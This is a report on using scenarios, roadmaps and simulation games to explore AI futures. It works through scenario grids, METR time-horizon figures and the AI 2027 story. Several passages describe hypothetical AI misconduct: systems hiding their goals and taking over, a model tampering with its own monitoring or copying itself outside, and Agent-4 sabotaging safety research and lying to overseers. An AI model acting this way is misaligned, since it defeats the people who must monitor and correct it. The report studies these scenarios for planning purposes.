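# Scenarios, roadmaps and simulation games for exploring good and bad AI futures

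## What scenarios, roadmaps and simulation games are for

People use scenarios, roadmaps and simulation games to think about a future that nobody can predict with much confidence. Armies and oil companies used them long before advanced AI became a policy question. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now use them to work out what could go well or badly as AI improves, and who could act in time. Readers often mistake the results for predictions, so this section first explains how each method differs from a forecast.

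### One question in four forms

Suppose a company builds the first AI system able to do most of the work of AI research. Will outside inspectors test it before the company starts using it?

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an event is, usually by a given date. A forecaster asked about the inspectors might say 40%. The futurist Erich Jantsch defined a forecast similarly in 1967, as "a probabilistic statement" about the future made with relatively high confidence (quoted in *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*). The number means little until the forecaster has defined the event precisely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the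 full automation of labour. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, have the same problem because definitions of AGI vary.

A *scenario* describes a course of events that could happen, whether or not its author thinks it likely. Planners use scenarios to test their plans. In one scenario, the inspectors ask for six weeks with the new system, the company learns that a rival is three weeks behind, and the board gives the inspectors ten days. The board's choice is a *branch point*, a moment when a named actor's decision (or a chance event) determines which way the story goes. A *scenario set* is several scenarios built together so that their differences cover the main uncertainties.

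A *roadmap* is an ordered list of steps, with actors and conditions, that leads from the present to a desired outcome. If the goal is inspection, the legislature might first give an agency the right of entry. The agency would then hire qualified inspectors, agree on a test with the companies, and try the test on a weaker system. Starting from the desired outcome and repeatedly asking what must happen first is called *backcasting*.

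In a *simulation game*, people play actors whose decisions change how the story unfolds. One player might run a company, another the inspectorate and a third a rival firm. If the company's player refuses to let the inspectors in, someone has to decide what happens next by using rules, dice or a facilitator's judgement, a process called *adjudication*. A *tabletop exercise* is usually a looser, facilitated discussion, often with assigned roles, in which participants respond to an unfolding situation. Some tabletop exercises are also simulation games, while others follow a script whatever the participants do.

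A forecast can turn into a roadmap. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the American semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps on it, and firms timed their research to keep pace with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A much-repeated date for AGI could work the same way, by attracting money and talent that speed up its development. This is one reason to be careful about presenting any AI future as settled.

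### Where the methods came from

Wargames are the oldest of the methods. Researchers at IDA, an American defence research institute, trace them from chaturanga, an Indian forerunner of chess about 1,500 years old, to the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of the 1700s and 1800s. After the Second World War Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, developed the scenario as a planning tool. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, described it as "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could lead plausibly to some situation. He valued it for showing "the branching points dependent upon critical choices" and denied that it was meant for prediction. In the 1970s Pierre Wack adapted the military method for business at Royal Dutch Shell, whose scenarios became famous with the 1973 oil crisis. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, points out that Wack, and Ian Wilson at General Electric,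 replaced Kahn's sequence of events with alternative end states, regardless of how the world might reach them. Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities, while Wack's team wrote two for international oil without assigning probabilities.

This report uses a definition of a scenario closer to Kahn's, because an end state without a path to it has no branch points. But Kahn thought planners should attend mostly to what can go wrong, and that what can go right is harder and usually less useful to explore through scenarios. An organiser who wants good outcomes examined as closely as bad ones has to correct for this bias deliberately.

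### What it means to leave an outcome open

To treat an outcome as open is to accept that someone's decision could still change it, even if the outcome is very likely. A passenger jet, for example, is almost certain to land safely, because the pilots and air traffic controllers will make many good decisions on the way down. An *inevitability claim* is a claim that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does.

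A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask for two probabilities of a good outcome, one with a policy and one without it. Someone who answers 60% and 30% thinks the policy raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points, while someone who answers 30% both times thinks it changes nothing. Each figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of an outcome given that something else happens. The gap between them roughly measures *perceived control*, which is how far a person thinks decisions can still change the outcome.

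A single overall figure cannot carry this information, since it is an average of the two, weighted by the chance that the policy passes:

P(good) = P(policy) × P(good, if policy) + P(no policy) × P(good, if no policy)

Suppose the first person gives the policy only a 10% chance of passing. Their overall figure is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30%, or 33%, and the second person's is 30%. Their forecasts are close, but the first has a strong reason to campaign for the policy and the second has none. The same arithmetic applies to the jet. If a good outcome has a 95% chance with a policy and 40% without, and the policy is 98% likely to pass, the overall probability is about 94%, but nearly all of that confidence depends on people doing what everyone expects of them. Sarma and colleagues object that a bare 20% forecast does not help a decision-maker judge whether any course of action would change it. They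 recommend asking how a forecast changes under different investments, strategies or diplomatic moves.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected answers of this kind from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The main results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required gene-synthesis firms to screen customers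 and orders. For rare events, the ratio is more informative than the difference. These measures remove about two-thirds of the risk, although the drop is only 0.85 of a percentage point, far smaller than the 30 points above.

The same participants were badly wrong about timing. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. This error matters less for their answers to the conditional questions, which assumed that the capability already existed.

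The test can mislead because a condition also implies the circumstances that brought it about. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes a forecast that the AI model Opus 5 made on the condition that Congress imposed a pause on AI. The forecast was 62%, but it was based mainly on the shock that would drive Congress to act within weeks, which would do damage of its own. A reader could easily have taken the figure for the effect of pausing, when it described the sort of world in which a pause happens. The essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares this mistake to misreading data on vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest a small benefit at most. A facilitator can reduce the problem by asking for the probability if the bill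 passes by one vote and again if it fails by one vote, with everything up to that day the same.

A person who says 30% twice has dismissed only one policy. They may still think that another policy, or the same policy two years earlier, would matter a great deal, and finding out takes more questions.

### Choosing a method by its purpose

In a 2020 review, Ellie Bartels, who co-directs RAND's gaming centre, sorted policy games into four types: system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. These types call for quite different designs. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) summarises her review.

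A system exploration game draws out what experts believe about how a problem works and how it may develop. For the inspection question, the organiser might seat a chip supplier, an insurer and a foreign regulator alongside the company, and watch who expects to hear of a refused inspection and who expects to act on it. Bartels, speaking on the podcast The Risk Calculus, favours a loose seminar for exploration and more structure for testing a hypothesis. An exploration game mostly produces a list of disagreements worth studying further.

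Alternative conditions games compare people's decisions in different circumstances. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano designed to find out whether cyber operations make a crisis escalate. Each player received one of four briefing packets, which varied whether a cyber event triggered the crisis and whether the player had a cyber response available. The researchers recorded whether the player escalated. More than 250 people took part, or about sixty per packet if the split was even. The more moves players can choose from, the more games it takes to find a pattern. An AI version could tell half the groups that the rival company is three weeks behind and the other half that it is a year behind.

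Controlling a game's conditions limits what we can learn from it. In the International Crisis War Game, another of Reddie and colleagues' cases, expert players spend three hours as a national security cabinet facing an adversary whose moves follow a script. Their first-round decisions don't affect the second round, so every team faces the same crisis and their responses can be compared. But nobody can cite such a game as evidence that the players' decisions would have made no difference, because the designers fixed that beforehand.

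Planners use innovation games to look for options that break with the status quo. *Wargaming for Innovation* (Rubel, 2019) gives an example from naval planning before the Second World War. An insight from games led planners to an alternative strategy of advancing step by step through the Mandated Islands, which Japan then governed. Rubel notes that the games did not predict the war or prescribe the new plan, and that officers with authority still had to accept the results and act on them.

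In an evaluation game, someone judges the participants against a standard. The standard might be that an AI company's incident team notifies the inspectorate within a day of finding that a model has copied itself to an outside server. The organiser should write the standard down before play starts, or the judges will gradually adjust it to fit whatever the team did. An evaluation game is also a poor way to find new ideas, because people who know they are being judged tend to follow the manual.

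Teaching is not one of Bartels's four types, but Lawfare lists it with exploration and analysis as one of the main uses of wargames. RAND Europe (2020) adds bringing groups together. A teaching game can succeed even if the teacher knows how it will end, as long as the players learn something. Persuasion is also an old use. Kahn praised scenarios for calling attention, "sometimes dramatically and persuasively", to possibilities that people would otherwise neglect.

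A game is often the wrong choice. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, Bartels advises sponsors to use another method if they want a number, and says a game comes too late once decision-makers have made up their minds. Forecasters are better suited to estimating a probability. A roadmap is better for a group that agrees on its goal but not on what to do first, and a scenario set can be used to test an existing plan. The case for a game is strongest when the outcome depends on how several parties react to one another, because a single author writing all the parts tends to make them too reasonable, or unreasonable in the same way. Even then, the game produces an account of choices and the reasons for them. The Hoover Institution, which keeps an archive of wargames, considers that account their main value, rather than any prediction of outcomes.

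### Time, staff and output

Playing time is a poor guide to how much work a game takes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish decision games of one to two hours, tabletop exercises, and multi-day wargames that take months to a year to plan. Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the AI race, is a half-day game that averages a little under five hours. The largest military wargames have tens to hundreds of participants, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). For written scenarios, Mitchell estimates in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* that the full process takes two weeks to several months, and offers a ten-hour version for people with less time.

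| Format | Time | People | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario or scenario set | Two weeks to several months; ten hours in the short version | Short version: 12–15 participants and a team of four | Narratives to test plans against, and a ranked list of uncertainties |
| Two-hour exercise | One to two hours of play | One small group, a facilitator and a note-taker | Close discussion of one or two decisions; good for teaching |
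| Half-day game | Three to five hours of play | Typically 8–12 players, plus facilitators | A record of choices over several rounds; comparisons, if repeated |
| Multi-day wargame | Months to a year of planning, then several days | Tens to hundreds in the largest | A detailed trial of plans and organisations, usually run once |

A large wargame, the last entry in the table, can take a year's budget, and one run shows only one course of events. If it ends in disaster, the organisers cannot tell whether the situation, the players or an unlucky dice roll caused it. The same money might pay for twenty half-day games with different groups, which would at least show how much the ending varies. The large game makes more sense when the organisers need detail, for example when three agencies want to find out whether their emergency procedures work together.

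A bigger budget does not remove every trade-off in designing a game. Reddie and colleagues describe a three-way tension between analytical use, realism and player engagement. A simple game gives clean data but may bore players, who then make careless moves. Realistic detail can also distort play. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation that some of these researchers helped to build, the map had no country names, but players still treated the large nation at the top as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. An AI game with a thinly disguised real company risks the same problem, since players will act out what they have read about its chief executive.

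### Why persuasion is not research

Rubel warns that a game designed to validate a concept the leadership favours will do so "whether or not the concept has actual merit". The organiser can shape the result by choosing who plays, what they know at the start, which moves they may make and what follows from each move. For example, a group campaigning for inspections could run a game twenty times with a rule that any uninspected AI system escapes human control in the fourth round, and never let the players arrange an inspection. The group could then truthfully say that all twenty games ended in catastrophe, but the games would provide no more evidence about AI than the rule did. A company that wanted to show that inspections are unnecessary could write the opposite rule and get twenty good outcomes.

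Persuasion is still a legitimate aim. A minister who has never pictured a crisis may prepare better after spending an afternoon in a simulated one, and the organisers can say openly that this was the purpose. Drama isn't a sign of bad faith either, since Reddie and colleagues argue that players' decisions are useful to a researcher only if the players care about the result. An exercise counts as research rather than persuasion if it could have produced a result its sponsor would not have liked. Organisers who want to report findings should be able to name such a result, and should publish the rules, the number of runs and the source of funding so that others can check. If a persuasive game produces an interesting idea, they can test it in a second exercise with rules written by someone else.

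## Building a set of AI scenarios that covers good, bad and mixed outcomes

An organiser can rig a scenario set as easily as a game, by leaving out futures the sponsor would rather not discuss. More often the omission is accidental, because a team writes up the futures it already had in mind and they all share an unexamined assumption. Working in a fixed order makes such gaps easier to find. The team first specifies the decision and the date, lists the forces that could change the outcome, and separates near-certain trends from real uncertainties. It then chooses the axes of a grid, describes a future in each cell, checks the descriptions for contradictions, and names early signs of each future.

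### Starting from a decision

Suppose a new national AI inspectorate has to settle its 2027 budget in January. It must decide how many inspectors to hire and how long an inspection should take, and it wants scenarios that run to late 2027. Even a vivid story about AI and the film industry does not belong in this set, because it would not change the number of inspectors.

The inspectorate's current plans probably already assume a particular future, even if nobody has said so. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, call this an organisation's "ghost scenario". At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and identified 15 unstated assumptions. Fazer's earlier what-if questions had been about its own results, such as a double-digit fall in sales volume. Its new questions were about the outside world, and one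 scenario covered what would happen to the company's crops if measures against climate change failed. The inspectorate's ghost scenario might be that companies finish a big model about twice a year and will wait for the test results.

The inspectorate should also keep its own choices off the list of uncertainties. *Instant Scenarios*, an OECD guide by two staff members, separates a team's own activities from its partners and from wider factors such as elections. Scenarios test how the team would act in a world it did not choose. Whether the legislature lets inspectors into AI companies is therefore an uncertainty for the inspectorate, while the number of inspectors is part of the plan under test. The legislature would instead treat access as part of its plan and the number of inspectors as an uncertainty.

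### From a long list to a few uncertainties

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a detailed account of how it built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions, and kept nine. The nine include automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, a clear front-runner among developers, an escalating US–China rivalry and a multilateral safety agreement. Each is defined so that someone could later check whether it had happened. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold.

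The team dropped factors that worked mainly through another factor on the list. It dropped public backlash because backlash mainly made a treaty more likely, and job losses because they depend on what AI agents can do. This avoids counting the same uncertainty twice, although a labour ministry would have kept job losses and dropped something else.

Near-certain trends go into every scenario. For example, an inspector who starts training in 2027 will still be inexperienced that December, however fast AI improves. The team has to revisit which factors it treats as near-certain and which as uncertain, because uncertainties get resolved. One of the Centre's 25 factors was the 2024 US presidential election, which was over before the scenarios were half written.

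### The two-by-two grid

The simplest way to turn uncertainties into scenarios is to pick the two that matter most, give each two opposite values and write one scenario for each of the four combinations. Unum, a British insurer described in Ramirez and colleagues' article, built its set on whether AI would mainly destroy jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. In a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims and worked out a chain of events that could lead to a given outcome by 2040. Unum ended up with four scenarios, including its ghost scenario.

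A grid makes people think about combinations they would otherwise skip. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses one to sort opinions rather than futures. One axis is how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as the years a clinical trial takes. The paper finds that many people take only the potential seriously and many take only the bottlenecks seriously, but few take both seriously. A team that lists AI futures as they come to mind could likewise miss those in which AI transforms society but bottlenecks slow its effects.

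A two-axis grid covers only two uncertainties, and the writer settles everything else without telling the reader. A grid also fails if its axes are strongly correlated. Someone who crosses "fast AI progress" with "heavy AI investment" will struggle to fill the two cells where one is present without the other.

### Combining many variables

*Morphological analysis* handles more variables by listing every combination of their values and removing those that make no sense. The Centre treated its nine factors as yes-or-no questions, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. It then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that could not occur together. For instance, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the US and China without automated AI research, because without it the governments would see too little at stake. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128 here.

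The four rules the Centre describes would still leave 210 combinations. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines by asking which differences would matter to a policymaker, so the choice of scenarios depended much more on judgement than on logic.

Some of the rules were also judgements. The Centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. Yet a government deciding whether to restrict open models needs to consider that future, because the restriction would give up benefits when there would be no large-scale misuse to prevent. A team can guard against such omissions by recording whether it excluded each combination as impossible, implausible or uninteresting, and asking a critic to review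 the combinations it excluded as uninteresting.

Definitions need the same care. The Centre first defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but when explaining one of its exclusions, it defines it as at least a year. An American company being a year ahead of every competitor contradicts a narrow lead under the first definition but is compatible with one under the second.

The UK Government Office for Science used the same method for its scenarios of AI in 2030. Its five uncertainties were capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. Each of its five scenarios, which include *AI Disappoints* and *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, has a single outcome, whereas the Centre gave every scenario two endings. The Centre also dropped rapid uptake from its list of uncertainties because it considered uptake mostly a consequence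 of other factors. Anyone who expects powerful AI to spread slowly will prefer the Office's choice to treat use as a separate uncertainty.

### Goods and harms in the same future

The Centre asked 20 experts from academia, civil society and government for comments, and deliberately invited nobody with a direct industry affiliation. The draft arms-race scenario assumed that rivalry would end in open conflict. Some of the experts argued that states might instead settle into a long and tense stand-off, so the Centre wrote both endings. Most of the experts it names work on AI policy, security or forecasting, and the Centre accepts that some perspectives may be missing.

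*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes its five scenarios year by year and places them on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated AI development is. The team used nine variables to find the scenarios and drew the grid afterwards to guide readers. The Centre did not assign likelihoods to them.

| Scenario and ending | Main goods | Main harms | What leads to this ending |
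|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau: A Bright Winter | Cheap AI on phones and laptops; time to adapt | AI shares crash; more cybercrime | A huge training run brings little improvement |
| The Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | Stronger cyber defences in the end | Ransomware, disinformation, lasting distrust | The run works, and outsiders strip the safeguards from an open-weight rival |
| Big AI: The Agent Economy | Fast growth, much cheaper goods | Graduate unemployment, inequality | Businesses hand much of their work to AI agents |
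| Big AI: Silicon Blackmail | Services that most people value | Three firms can block laws they dislike | The firms threaten to withdraw, and governments give in |
| Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia | New medical treatments; 7% annual growth | Power in the hands of a few licensed firms; some job losses | Researchers learn to detect deception in AI, and states sign a treaty |
| Diplomacy: Unstable Pause | The strongest models stay off the market for over two years | Secret military development | Researchers can no longer read the models' reasoning, and trust erodes |
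| Arms Race: Hot War | None described | War over Taiwan, with nuclear threats | China invades after the US refuses a pause |
| Arms Race: Multipolar World | War avoided; outside auditors in data centres | Market crash, constant fear of conflict | China blockades Taiwan, and both sides then make concessions |
| Take-off: The Cognitive Revolution | Abundance, better health, basic income | People lose their grip on politics | AI systems go on acting broadly in people's interests |
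| Take-off: Loss of Control | Comfort for people in protected zones | Assassinations; the population eventually falls to 220 million | AI systems had hidden their real goals |

Nearly every ending has something in both middle columns, so the set shows mixed outcomes well. The last column is more uneven. In *Licensed Utopia*, a reader can follow the causes. A summit in 2028 funds safety research, a method for detecting deception follows in 2029, and a treaty in 2031 introduces licences, inspections and a 25% tax on licensed companies. At each step, the reader can ask who had to act and whether they would.

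*The Cognitive Revolution* doesn't explain why its outcome is good. Companies postpone safety work, managers sideline researchers who raise doubts, and some staff suspect that the AI systems are only pretending to behave, yet most of the systems turn out to behave fairly well. Readers learn only that people might be lucky. The writer could fix this by adding a decision that helps explain the outcome, such as a company's board halting deployment for three months to look for hidden goals, and by showing what was lost by the delay.

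The two *Take-off* endings also show the problem with a set of only one utopia and one catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that utopian and dystopian visions tend to share a picture of AI as a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being. If the Centre had published only this pair, its readers would have had no scenario for a world without such an AI.

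One of the five scenarios, *The Plateau*, has progress levelling off by late 2026, which has not happened. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports findings that look closer to *Take-off*. In that scenario, AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, although innovation as a whole speeds up only 1.5 times. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it allowed several interpretations. A team that wants a slow scenario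 today should start it from the end of 2026 and have progress stall later.

### Putting numbers on the pace of progress

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon after *t* months is:

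horizon = 27 × 2^(t/d) hours

If the current pace of doubling every 3.6 months holds for a year, 27 hours grows to about 270 hours (27 × 2^(12/3.6)), or nearly seven working weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's older estimate, it grows to about 89 hours, or a little over two working weeks. If progress stalls, it stays at 27 hours, or about three and a half working days.

Each figure needs a cause before it can be used in a scenario. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives one for the slowdown. Companies have gained a great deal by devoting more of their computing power to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but they cannot keep multiplying that share once it is already large. The post expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It had not returned by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent to a tenfold increase in a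 year. A blockade of Taiwan that cut off the supply of AI chips could cause a stall.

Readers tend to mistake the middle of three scenarios for the forecast. Here that would be 89 hours, which is the old trend applied to a new starting point, not the current trend or an average of expert opinion. Labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" encourage the mistake, so it is better to name each scenario after its cause, or to write an even number of them. Taking the midpoint between two schools of thought does not produce a sensible middle scenario either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of AI 2027, a well-known story of very rapid progress.

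The axis depends on an imperfect measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would turn 270 hours into anything from 220 to 350. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples are not always equally difficult. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

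*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It compares horizons on METR's scale, estimated from models' general capability scores, with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The inspectorate can still use the axis, as long as readers don't take "270 hours" to mean that a model can do seven weeks of work in any office job.

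### Crossing pace with policy

The inspectorate's second axis is whether the law gives its staff access to a new AI system before the company starts using it internally. Three values of pace and two of policy make six cells. Each cell should contain something good and something bad, or the grid will read as an argument for one column.

| Task length in late 2027 | Inspectors have a right of entry | Inspectors have no right of entry |
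|---|---|---|
| About 270 hours | Inspectors stop a system that had tampered with its own monitoring; a useful medical model waits two months behind it | Companies finish long research projects cheaply; outsiders hear of a serious failure months late |
| About 89 hours | Tests keep up with new models; small firms struggle with the cost | Two companies invite inspectors in and publish the results; a third refuses |
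| 27 hours | Staff become skilled on familiar systems; half of them have little to do | Companies compete on price and reliability; criminals find new uses for old models |

Suppose the team now tests a plan to hire forty permanent inspectors and allow six weeks for each inspection. In the top row, the longest task that AI can handle grows by about 30% during those six weeks, so the results are partly out of date by the time they arrive. In the bottom row, many of the forty inspectors are idle. A smaller permanent staff, with money set aside for outside testers and the power to inspect again after a major update, does tolerably well in all six cells.

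Each future also needs early signs, with a date and someone responsible for checking them. By May 2027 the horizon would be about 86 hours at the current pace, 49 hours at the slower one and 27 hours in a stall. One measurement will not be enough to tell which pace is right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought this much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to that abandoned forecast, though the two are only loosely comparable because the figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. The inspectorate would do better to wait until results from several models fit the same pace. The policy axis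 is easier to track, because a bill has published stages and a budget.

### Trying the set on people who disagree

Before using the set, the team should show it to people with different views on the pace of AI and ask each which scenario is closest to what they expect. If none is close, the set is probably missing a scenario.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. The top row of the grid could suit both of them,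 since they disagree mostly about what happens after 2027. That row is enough for planning a one-year budget, but a law meant to last ten years needs scenarios that extend to the years where their forecasts differ. Unum similarly wrote scenarios for 2040 to test a strategy for 2030.

Kapoor and colleagues would find a different gap in the grid, because its top row assumes that longer tasks mean larger effects. They also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the effects. They also see a growing difference between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Some of METR's results are consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on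 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

The team can fix this by adding a third uncertainty, whether the gains carry over to open-ended work, which makes twelve combinations. In a stall, the difference is small enough to ignore over one year, so ten remain. The team can write up the four or five that would change its hiring most. METR's test-design exercise offers an early sign, because if METR's staff wanted to use a model's designs, that would be evidence that the gains carry over.

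Even people who agree that AI research is speeding up disagree about where it leads. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away, and expects it to go badly if it comes that fast. Davidson (2026), who was one of the Centre's experts, drew on the same assessment in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, calling it "far from inevitable". Progress has roughly doubled without running short of computing power for experiments, but a shortage could still come later. A longer-range set of scenarios therefore needs one in which AI does nearly all AI research and progress then slows for lack of chips.

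### Drafting scenarios with language models

Writing up the cells takes time, but language models can do much of the work. The OECD guide offers seven prompts to use in order. The first gives the model a description of the organisation, its partners and the wider factors. The next three ask for the organisation's main objectives and for changes that could disrupt them. The fifth asks for four contrasting stories, the sixth for two questions that each story raises, and the seventh for a table of opportunities and threats. The user corrects each answer before giving the next prompt. The two authors had minutes for a job that normally takes weeks, and they spent half their time on the description for the first prompt.

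Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time for producing narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Each company employs one of the article's authors, so the estimate comes from people with a stake in the method. It also excludes the workshops, where the managers debated.

According to the OECD paper, such drafts are good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for official publication without thorough review. Its warning that the tools "don't conduct research or analysis" is outdated, because current models can search for sources and read them, but its advice to check for bias still applies. A model asked for four contrasting AI futures may well return four familiar ones. A team can check this by running the same prompt several times in fresh sessions and counting how many distinct causes appear. At Unum, staff asked the model to argue for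 and against each assumption and to link to its sources, then read those sources themselves. Fazer had outside experts review the drafts.

One of Fazer's prompts asked the model to make a description "more captivating". This is risky for AI scenarios because the easiest way to enliven a dull but plausible future is to add a disaster or a miracle that nobody in the workshop proposed. It is safer to use models to check scenarios. The inspectorate could give its definitions and all its combinations to a model and ask it to find contradictions, which might well have caught the Centre's two definitions of a narrow lead. The inspectorate could also ask the model to list who made each good outcome happen and what they gave up, and send back any story for which the list is empty.

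## Writing one detailed story with branches: AI 2027

A writer can follow one future month by month and let it fork at a single decision, rather than cover several futures briefly as a scenario set does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario of this kind, appeared on 3 April 2025. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and surpass people at every task by the end of that year. Depending on how a committee votes, AI then kills almost everyone in 2030 or brings an age of prosperity.

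Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published AI 2027. He described the story to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast". Planners usually keep scenarios and forecasts separate, and most of the arguments about AI 2027 arise because it combines them.

### How the authors wrote it

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and past trends become a poor guide. According to the foreword, the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from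 more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The authors published numerical forecasts alongside the story, but not all of them shaped it, as co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The forecasts of computing power came early and were used directly in the story. For the AI's goals, the authors listed several hypotheses and used the likeliest, which Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The forecasts of dates came late and mainly explained what the authors already thought. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes.

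Picking the most likely event every month would not have produced a realistic story either. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely event would leave it out, even though the chance that it happens within two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably has too few such events, although critics could easily have attacked each one.

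### The vote in October 2027

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is far better than people at AI research and has goals of its own. DeepCent, a Chinese rival helped by an earlier OpenBrain model that China stole, is two months behind.

OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect Agent-4 of scheming but cannot prove it. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 normally puts effort into quietly sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts of deception and takeover at odd moments, but they also give false alarms. Experiments on other models suggest that the company's methods would not reliably detect scheming by Agent-4. A whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

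The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring at almost full speed. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project points out that committee members would also personally lose a lot of power by slowing down. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would switch the ending.

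| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and it designs a successor loyal to itself | Staff cut the link between its copies, question them separately, catch them lying and shut it down |
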